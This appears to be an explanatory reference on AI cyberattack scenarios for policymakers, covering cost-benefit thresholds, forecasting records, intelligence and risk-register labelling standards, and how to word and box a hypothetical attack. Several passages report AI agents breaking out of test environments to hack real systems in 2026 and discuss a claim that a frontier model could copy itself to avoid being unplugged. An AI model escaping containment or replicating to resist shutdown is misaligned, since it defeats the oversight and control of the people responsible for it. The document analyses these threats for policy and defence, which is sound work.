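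In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it. Governments can encourage tests before a model's release, protect outside researchers who look for faults, and monitor harms afterwards. Even a weak scenario may justify such measures. For example, if officials cannot tell whether AI agents are getting into water companies through help desks, they can require the companies to report attempts. After a year, officials would have a count, although it would miss any attempts nobody noticed.

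Waiting can also lead to worse laws. Dean Ball (2026), in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, supports some regulation of catastrophic risks but fears that officials who ignore them will panic after a dramatic event and go too far. An older case in Lawson (2011) fits this concern. The US Navy had long wanted to keep amateur radio operators off its frequencies, and it succeeded in 1912, after reports that amateurs might have hampered the rescue of survivors from the *Titanic*. The amateurs' part was uncertain, so even a documented disaster can lead to policy that rests on weak evidence.

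### What does waiting cost?

In *Cyber threats*, Dunn Cavelty quotes the security scholar Barry Buzan, who says that setting the threshold for action too low "risks paranoia", while setting it too high means preparing for major assaults too late.

The best setting depends on the cost of the measure. Suppose an attack has a probability *p* of happening in a given year and would cause a loss *L*. If a precaution costs *C* a year and prevents a share *r* of the loss, it pays for itself on average when

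p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

In an invented case, an attack would cost Northmere 200 million pounds, and a precaution costing 1 million pounds a year would prevent half of that loss. The precaution is worthwhile if the yearly probability of an attack is above 1%. The earlier calculation from a single cyber-range score produced 7.5% with the higher guesses and 0.36% with the lower ones, so people who made different guesses would disagree about whether to pay for the precaution. Both groups would accept a measure that cost 50,000 pounds a year and prevented a tenth of the loss, because it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.25%.

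Much of the dispute is about *L*. If the loss is the end of civilisation, the threshold is so low that almost any precaution looks worthwhile. Lawson's history of resilient societies gives reason to doubt that a cyberattack would cause a loss that large, even if the attack itself is likely. He would also include the harm done by bad policy in *C*. But if the loss would be large and irreversible, it is risky to wait for the first documented case, since that case may be the catastrophe.

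For smaller attacks, officials can now draw on documented incidents. According to Enikos, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that criminals were using ARTEX, an open-source tool that connects AI models to hacking software. The operators choose the targets and the software works out how to reach them. The FBI linked ARTEX to the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions, apparently the campaign that Axios had described. Three days later, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported Google's findings about another tool. A government that wants to limit AI-assisted theft can start from such reports and needs scenarios mainly for larger attacks that have no precedent.

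### Does fear prompt useful action?

Frightening scenarios do seem to attract attention. Lawson wrote in 2011 that doom scenarios appeared to have "paid off", and listed the creation of a White House cybersecurity coordinator, the military's Cyber Command and several bills in Congress. But real attacks on Estonia, Georgia and Google in the same period could also have led to these measures, and the creation of new offices does not show that anyone became safer.

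*The Day After*, the film that gave the exercises their name, may be the best example of a useful scare. President Ronald Reagan saw it before it was broadcast. He knew it was fiction but, as Lawson notes, wrote in his diary that it helped to change his views on nuclear war. One diary entry can't show how much the film affected his decisions, but it is hard to argue that openly invented catastrophes never influence leaders, or that their influence is always bad.

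Fear can also take attention from practical work. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne accepts that the 2026 incidents with AI agents were serious. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), he says that companies should have been strengthening their systems, but that people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, listed steps that developers could take without settling the argument about doom, such as monitoring their agents and limiting what they may do.

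Ball's account suggests that officials can respond to evidence of a capability without a hypothetical scenario of its use. He had criticised the Trump administration for underrating catastrophic risks. After Anthropic announced Mythos, he noticed a change, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks seemed to favour releasing such models in stages. Washington was alarmed by a real model with hacking abilities that its developer had tested.

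### Whose interests does a scenario serve?

A company might choose a scenario because it is likely, or because it supports a policy that suits the company. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers AI companies deciding how governments will regulate them a more immediate danger than the destruction of humanity. The Axios report gives some support to this suspicion, since it describes executives who want to influence future laws. It also says that most security professionals see AI as the only answer to the misuse of freely available models, a belief that benefits anyone who sells AI.

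Tobacco companies gained by asking for more evidence, but Brito and Watkins thought that security contractors gained by exaggerating a threat. AI companies may gain from either. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in Washington in late July to push for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model. A month later, CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of “limited window”* reported that OpenAI had joined more than 100 signatories in warning of sophisticated AI-enabled attacks.

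The same warning can have opposite explanations. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale. That disclosure could deter investors, but it could also protect the company if they later sued. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that some people treat developers' alarm as proof that the danger is real, while others see it as an excuse for developers to slow their own spending. The essay recommends examining the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers.

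The critics have commercial interests as well. Guerrero-Saade's employer sells security products, and so does Illumio, whose chief executive told Axios that defences "are not prepared to keep up". The two men drew different lessons from the same events despite this shared interest, so motive alone can't show who is right.

Developers' interests help show which scenarios are missing. A developer has less reason to imagine a disaster caused by its own negligence than one caused by a foreign criminal. The reported exercises are better in this respect than a cynic might expect, because they include agents that break out of a company's internal tests. Even so, a legislator who hears only the companies' scenarios can't know what they left out, and should also ask for scenarios from people who won't have to comply with the resulting law.

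### Forecasts and events

Some predictions of cyber catastrophe are now more than thirty years old.

| What people predicted or imagined | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1994: a former intelligence official, quoted by the futurist Alvin Toffler, says he could "shut down America" with $1 million and 20 people | Lawson had seen nothing close to it by 2011 |
| 1996: in RAND's exercise, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks | In October 2026, with the US and Iran at war, Lawson called cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far |
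| 2010: Richard Clarke and Robert Knake imagine an attack that disrupts or destroys all US infrastructure in 15 minutes and kills thousands | No attack on this scale had happened by the time of Lawson's paper |
| Before 2026: experts warn that AI will one day carry out complex attacks in many steps | OpenAI's agents did so at Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within 6–12 months | The period ends in September 2027 |

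RAND's entry was an exercise, so counting it as a failed forecast would be unfair. Most of the others had no probability attached, and some had no date, so nobody can say exactly when they failed. Warnings may also have prompted defences that prevented the attacks, but anyone who claims this needs evidence of what the defences stopped.

A long period without a catastrophe is informative. If the chance of one were 10% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 30 years would be only about 4% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). At 2% a year, it would be about 55%. Thirty quiet years are therefore good evidence against the view that a catastrophe was close throughout the period, but weak evidence against the view that there was a small chance each year. They are also a poor guide to the next decade if AI has changed what attackers can do. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, an interview with Joshua Saxe, Meta's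 former technical lead for AI security, covers why the predicted cyber Pearl Harbor never happened and whether swarms of AI agents could change that.

Warnings about AI agents have a better record. Saxe discusses why the Hugging Face breach did not surprise people who work on AI safety, and Johnson describes a series of cases in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers hacked their way onto the open internet. These cases confirm that agents can leave a test environment and attack real systems, but not that the later steps in a doom scenario, such as the loss of a country's power supply, would follow.

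An incident that matches an earlier scenario doesn't show that the scenario's author gave it the right probability. If 200 different scenarios each have an independent 1% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Whoever wrote a scenario that comes true will look far-sighted, even though 1% was the correct estimate, and few people will remember the other scenarios.

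Judging a forecaster requires counting the events that did not happen as well as those that did. The Brier score includes both. It is the average of (p − o)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an alarmist gives each of ten possible disasters a 90% chance, a sceptic gives each 10%, and one of them happens. The alarmist scores 0.01 and the sceptic 0.81 on that disaster alone, but over all ten the alarmist scores 0.73 and the sceptic 0.09.

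Nobody can calculate such a score for most of the forecasts in the table, because they don't include probabilities. "Within six to 12 months" at least sets a deadline, but a forecaster would also have to say beforehand what would count as the forecast coming true. Otherwise, if there were a week of bank failures in 2027 but water service continued, supporters and critics could disagree about whether the forecast had been right.

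### Disputes that a label could settle

Some of this argument is about whether people are preparing for a disaster or predicting one. OpenAI says its scenarios are preparation, while Axios describes insiders who expect a disaster. Both accounts can be true if the exercises are separate from the insiders' predictions, and labeling each would have made this clear. Stating who carried out the South Korean theft, and what role AI played, might also have kept "rogue AI agents" out of Digital Trends' version.

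Other disputes would continue even if reports always labelled scenarios and incidents correctly. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Amodei's forecast "not a credible warning", according to Johnson. Martin knew it was a forecast, but he objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break into so many machines or how their network would survive and escape the police.

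When someone states a step in a scenario, others can test it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, claimed that people could not unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that Anthropic's best models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. His answer does not cover smaller models that run on ordinary computers, but it gives Coxon's supporters a specific point to rebut.

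Labels would not settle disagreements about values either. Two legislators could agree that an attack is hypothetical, that its yearly probability is 1% and that a precaution would cost a million pounds, and still vote differently because one would rather spend the money on hospitals. The experiments on labelled stories also suggest that a more vivid scenario may influence both legislators more than it should, even if they remember that it is invented.

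## How can a report write and label a scenario so that it is not misread?

A vivid story may still influence readers despite its label, but an author can at least make clear what they are claiming. Intelligence analysts, emergency planners, journalists and AI evaluators have written rules for similar problems. An author can borrow from each, though none of the rules were written with AI attack scenarios in mind.

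### Facts, assumptions and judgements

US intelligence agencies got their rules after producing a flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in October 2002. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered checks on whether analysts "properly caveat" their judgements, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replaced that version with *Analytic Standards* in 2015 and has since made technical amendments.

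Under the directive, analysts should "clearly distinguish statements that convey underlying intelligence information" from those that "convey assumptions or judgments". An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. In the earlier cyber range calculation, the model's 6 successes in 10 attempts were information. The guess about how well that result would carry over to a defended network was an assumption, and the final estimate of the chance of an attack was a judgement.

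ODNI also wants analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and to explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should name "indicators that, if detected, would alter judgments". Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) agreed that the directive's underlying concepts also apply outside government.

The British standards, from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025), are similar but add that a judgement should be falsifiable. It needs a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. "AI agents could attack water companies" fails this test because no event could show it to be wrong.

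### Words for likelihood

Both countries tie words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability. The British scale, called the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US directive | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
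| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

British analysts use words to express likelihood because an exact figure would suggest more precision than most of their judgements have. The UK government also wants to discourage phrases that imply a judgement without making one, such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which is the form many AI attack scenarios take.

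Analysts in both countries distinguish likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that estimate is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers can confuse the two. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

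### Worst cases and re-enactments

Emergency planners routinely write about events that have not happened. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, the planners write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office wrote that such scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

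Internal guidance for assessors, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), requires scenarios to be "challenging yet plausible" and based on appropriate background information. It also identifies overly specific descriptions as a problem because they may prevent assessors from completing parts of the assessment.

The register's entry for a future pandemic shows why a report should explain each percentage. The planners estimate a 5–25% chance of such a pandemic over five years, and they assume that up to 50% of the population would fall ill. The guide says that the real share who fall ill could be higher or lower. A headline writer who confused the two figures could report a 50% chance of a pandemic.

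The guide describes a likelihood of 5–25% as "High", but on the yardstick British intelligence analysts use, a 15% chance is "highly unlikely". Each label is correct by its own definition, so an author should print the number and the period it covers beside the word.

In its 2014 code of ethics, the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) told journalists to "Clearly label illustrations and re-enactments." The case for labelling an invented attack is stronger, because a re-enactment at least copies a real event. In an older version of the code, still in circulation as SPJ (2018), the society also told journalists to make sure that headlines and quotations "do not misrepresent".

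The code is voluntary. SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) reports that members approved a revision in October 2026, with 93% in favour, so an author should quote the 2014 line with its date. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) describes the August draft, which avoided the term "AI" but held journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they used. Under that wording, a journalist would be responsible if an AI-written summary dropped the word "hypothetical".

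Many AI scenarios start from a developer's test results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Its designers expect to update it as the science develops. Reviewers give a developer's report 1 point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets and nothing for the rest. The points are for reporting, so a developer who clearly described a weak test could still score well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes the standard as a checklist for developers and compares it with three developer reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed.

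### A misleading scenario and its repair

The company and the events in this passage are invented, and the passage is misleading on purpose.

> *Invented example of a misleading scenario:* On the last weekend in March, an AI agent used a contractor's login to enter the network of Northmere Water, which supplies 400,000 homes. By Monday it had locked every customer record. Such attacks now succeed 60% of the time.

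| Words in the passage | What a reader may wrongly conclude | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "entered", "had locked" | The attack happened | Put "hypothetical" in the sentence and use "would" |
| "Northmere Water, which supplies 400,000 homes" | A real company could confirm the attack | Write "a water company" |
| "succeed 60% of the time" | Criminals have tried this often, and most succeeded | Give the count, the tester and the conditions |

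The 60% comes from 6 successes in 10 attempts on AISI's cyber range. The misleading passage presents this small set of simulation results as a general fact about crime.

> **Hypothetical attack on a water company.** In this hypothetical attack, criminals who had stolen a contractor's login would give it to an AI agent, which would lock a water company's customer records. In a real test in 2026, an AI model finished a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but it started inside the network and faced no active defenders. If an attacker already had such a login, the chance of a successful attack on one defended company within a year would be about 0.4% to 7.5%, depending mainly on three guesses.

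The two final percentages come from the earlier calculation, which used three invented guesses. They illustrate what an estimate should look like and don't measure the real danger to any company.

The revised scenario omits the weekend and the number of homes because they made the story more vivid without adding evidence. Removing them partly answers the objection that readers skip caveats. Even a bold label did not work for about a third of the readers in Green and Brock's study, so an author should both add a warning and remove details that might persuade readers for the wrong reason.

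An author can also test the passage on people who have not seen it before, by asking them a day later whether the attack happened. This is a proposal of this reference, and a small test has limits. If all 20 test readers answer correctly, the highest rate of misreading *q* that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level solves this equation:

(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05

The upper limit is about 14%, so as many as one reader in seven might still misread the passage. With 100 correct answers out of 100, the limit falls to about 3%.

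People who quote a report often omit its caveats. The repaired passage is harder to misread when quoted in part, because the wording of each sentence shows what kind of claim it is. Even if someone quoted only the first sentence and cut "In this hypothetical attack", readers would still see that criminals "would" give a login to an agent. "Could" would be less clear, because it can also mean "were able to". The second sentence includes "simulated", and the third starts with "If".

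Press coverage of the 2026 register suggests that journalists can keep wording that marks a scenario as hypothetical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* opens by referring to new "scenarios" that "could theoretically result in mass casualties". One article doesn't show what most journalists do, but this reporter had a source that used the word "scenario" throughout.

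### How much hedging?

Cautious wording can hide a real danger. If an author writes that an agent "might potentially be able to" lock the records, readers can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 40%. ODNI tells analysts that they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

The repaired passage has only one hedge for each uncertain claim, and none for the test result, because the model did finish the simulated attack. An author can also describe potential damage in strong terms. After further analysis, the planners behind the UK register raised the impact score for a water supply failure to 5, or "catastrophic", without suggesting that one was under way.

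The choice of scale affects how serious a small probability looks. The lower estimate for the water company, 0.36% a year before rounding, is below the lowest range in the US directive, and on the British yardstick it is a "remote chance". The higher one, 7.5%, is "very unlikely" in the US and falls between two British terms. The register covers low probabilities in more detail, with bands below 0.2%, from 0.2% to 1%, from 1% to 5%, from 5% to 25% and above 25%. Its planners assess malicious attacks over two years. If the yearly chance *p* stays the same and the years are independent, the two-year chance is

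1 − (1 − p)²

This gives about 0.7% for the lower estimate and 14% for the higher one, which are two bands apart. For a rare attack that would do great damage, the register's bands are therefore more useful than a vocabulary that uses the same term for every probability below 5%.

### A box to go with the scenario

A reader needs more than three sentences to check the repaired passage, so the box below contains the remaining details. AISI's test and the South Korean thefts are real, but the author's search for similar cases is invented.

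| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Hypothetical. This is not a record of a real attack or a prediction of the most likely one. |
| What was measured | AISI reported in May 2026 that a version of Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The model started inside the network and faced no active defenders. |
| What is assumed | The attackers have a working login. The guesses are a 10–50% chance that the test result carries over to a defended network, a 30–50% chance that the attackers can use such a model, and a 20–50% chance that they then try. |
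| Nearest documented case | In November 2026 the FBI linked ARTEX, a tool that connects AI models to hacking software, to the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions. It differs in the type of victim and in the harm, which was theft and not locked records. |
| What has not been observed | The author found no report of criminals using an AI agent to lock a water company's records. |
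| Last checked | 14 November 2026 |
| What would change the status | The victim or an investigator confirms such an attack and publishes evidence of what the AI system did. |

The first field follows the journalists' rule on re-enactments and the practice of British officials. The UK government's *Economic impact of a systemic cyber incident rail sector scenario* calls its imagined attack on train communications "a hypothetical scenario and not a prediction" just before summarising it, and describes the results as "indicative only".

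The fields for measurements and assumptions apply ODNI's distinction between information and assumptions. The measurements field also extends the aim of STREAM, a standard that covers chemistry and biology, to a cyber test. The assumptions field has a precedent in the Cabinet Office's 2023 register, where the entry *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water* has a separate "Key assumptions" heading.

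This reference proposes the field for the nearest documented case. The UK register's planners similarly connect new scenarios to real events. They added a cyberattack on water infrastructure to reflect reported attacks on the water sector, and a "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024. But a reader who learns only that a scenario reflects real attacks may think the scenario itself happened, so the box also needs to state how it differs from the documented case.

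The field for what nobody has observed is also a proposal, although both ODNI and PHIA want analysts to identify important gaps in their information. The wording "The author found no report" is deliberately narrower than "this has never happened", because victims may keep quiet. The date last checked is another proposal, which builds on ODNI's advice to consider how old information is and whether it is still current. The last field comes directly from the directive's indicators and PHIA's demand for falsifiable judgements.

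Putting a scenario in a tidy box could make weak assumptions look official. The best protection is to show how much the answer depends on them. Here, the whole gap between 0.4% and 7.5% comes from the three guesses. An author could also add a confidence rating of high, moderate or low, as British analysts do, and state the main source of doubt. An estimate based on one measurement and three guesses would be hard to rate above low. ATLAS grades and similar marks describe individual steps rather than the whole attack, so they belong in the measured field, never in the status.

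The box also leaves out details that would help attackers, such as commands, flaws in named software and routes through a network. Readers can judge the evidence without them. Avoiding sensitive details is harder for the UK register, which describes its approach as "transparent by default" but omits some highly sensitive subjects, while the full assessment stays classified. If an author has to withhold an assumption, the box should say that one is missing and who has reviewed it. Readers will then know that the list is incomplete, though they will have to trust the reviewer about the missing assumption.

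### When part of the scenario happens

The box was soon out of date. On 16 November, two days after the date on the box, Google was reported to have found a fully automated AI cyberattack by Russian-speaking hackers. An author updating the box would have to compare that attack with the South Korean thefts and might have to replace the nearest documented case, but the attack on the water company would still be hypothetical.

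The report needs a larger change if criminals carry out some of the scenario's steps. In an invented case, a water company announces in February 2027 that criminals used an AI agent and a contractor's login to copy its customer records, and that staff disconnected the agent before it could lock anything. An outside investigator confirms this from the logs.

The author should keep "Hypothetical" as the status and add that part of the attack has since happened. The new case replaces the South Korean one and differs from the scenario only in that the agent copied the records without locking them. The entry for what nobody has observed stays the same because it covers only the locking of records, and AISI's measurement also stays the same. There is now some support for the assumption that criminals would try this attack, but one attempt doesn't show how often others will try, so the author would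 need a reason for any new percentage.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence wants analysts to say whether a major judgement has changed since their last publication, and whether new information or different reasoning changed it. For a scenario, a dated line under the box is enough: "Changed on 20 February 2027 after a confirmed theft of records by an AI agent." The author should also keep the old version available, because people will have quoted it.

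If criminals later use an AI agent to lock a water company's records, as a scenario described, the incident needs its own entry, written from what investigators found. The author should not just change "would lock" to "locked" in the scenario, because the real attackers may have broken in differently or done more of the work themselves than the scenario described. The scenario can keep its original date and link to the new entry.

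The author also has to restore the earlier entry, and say why, if investigators discover that the criminals in February used an ordinary script and no AI, or if the source withdraws its claim, as MIT Sloan did with its ransomware paper. The 2014 journalists' code calls for prompt and prominent corrections, and a correction in the status field is more prominent than one in a footnote.
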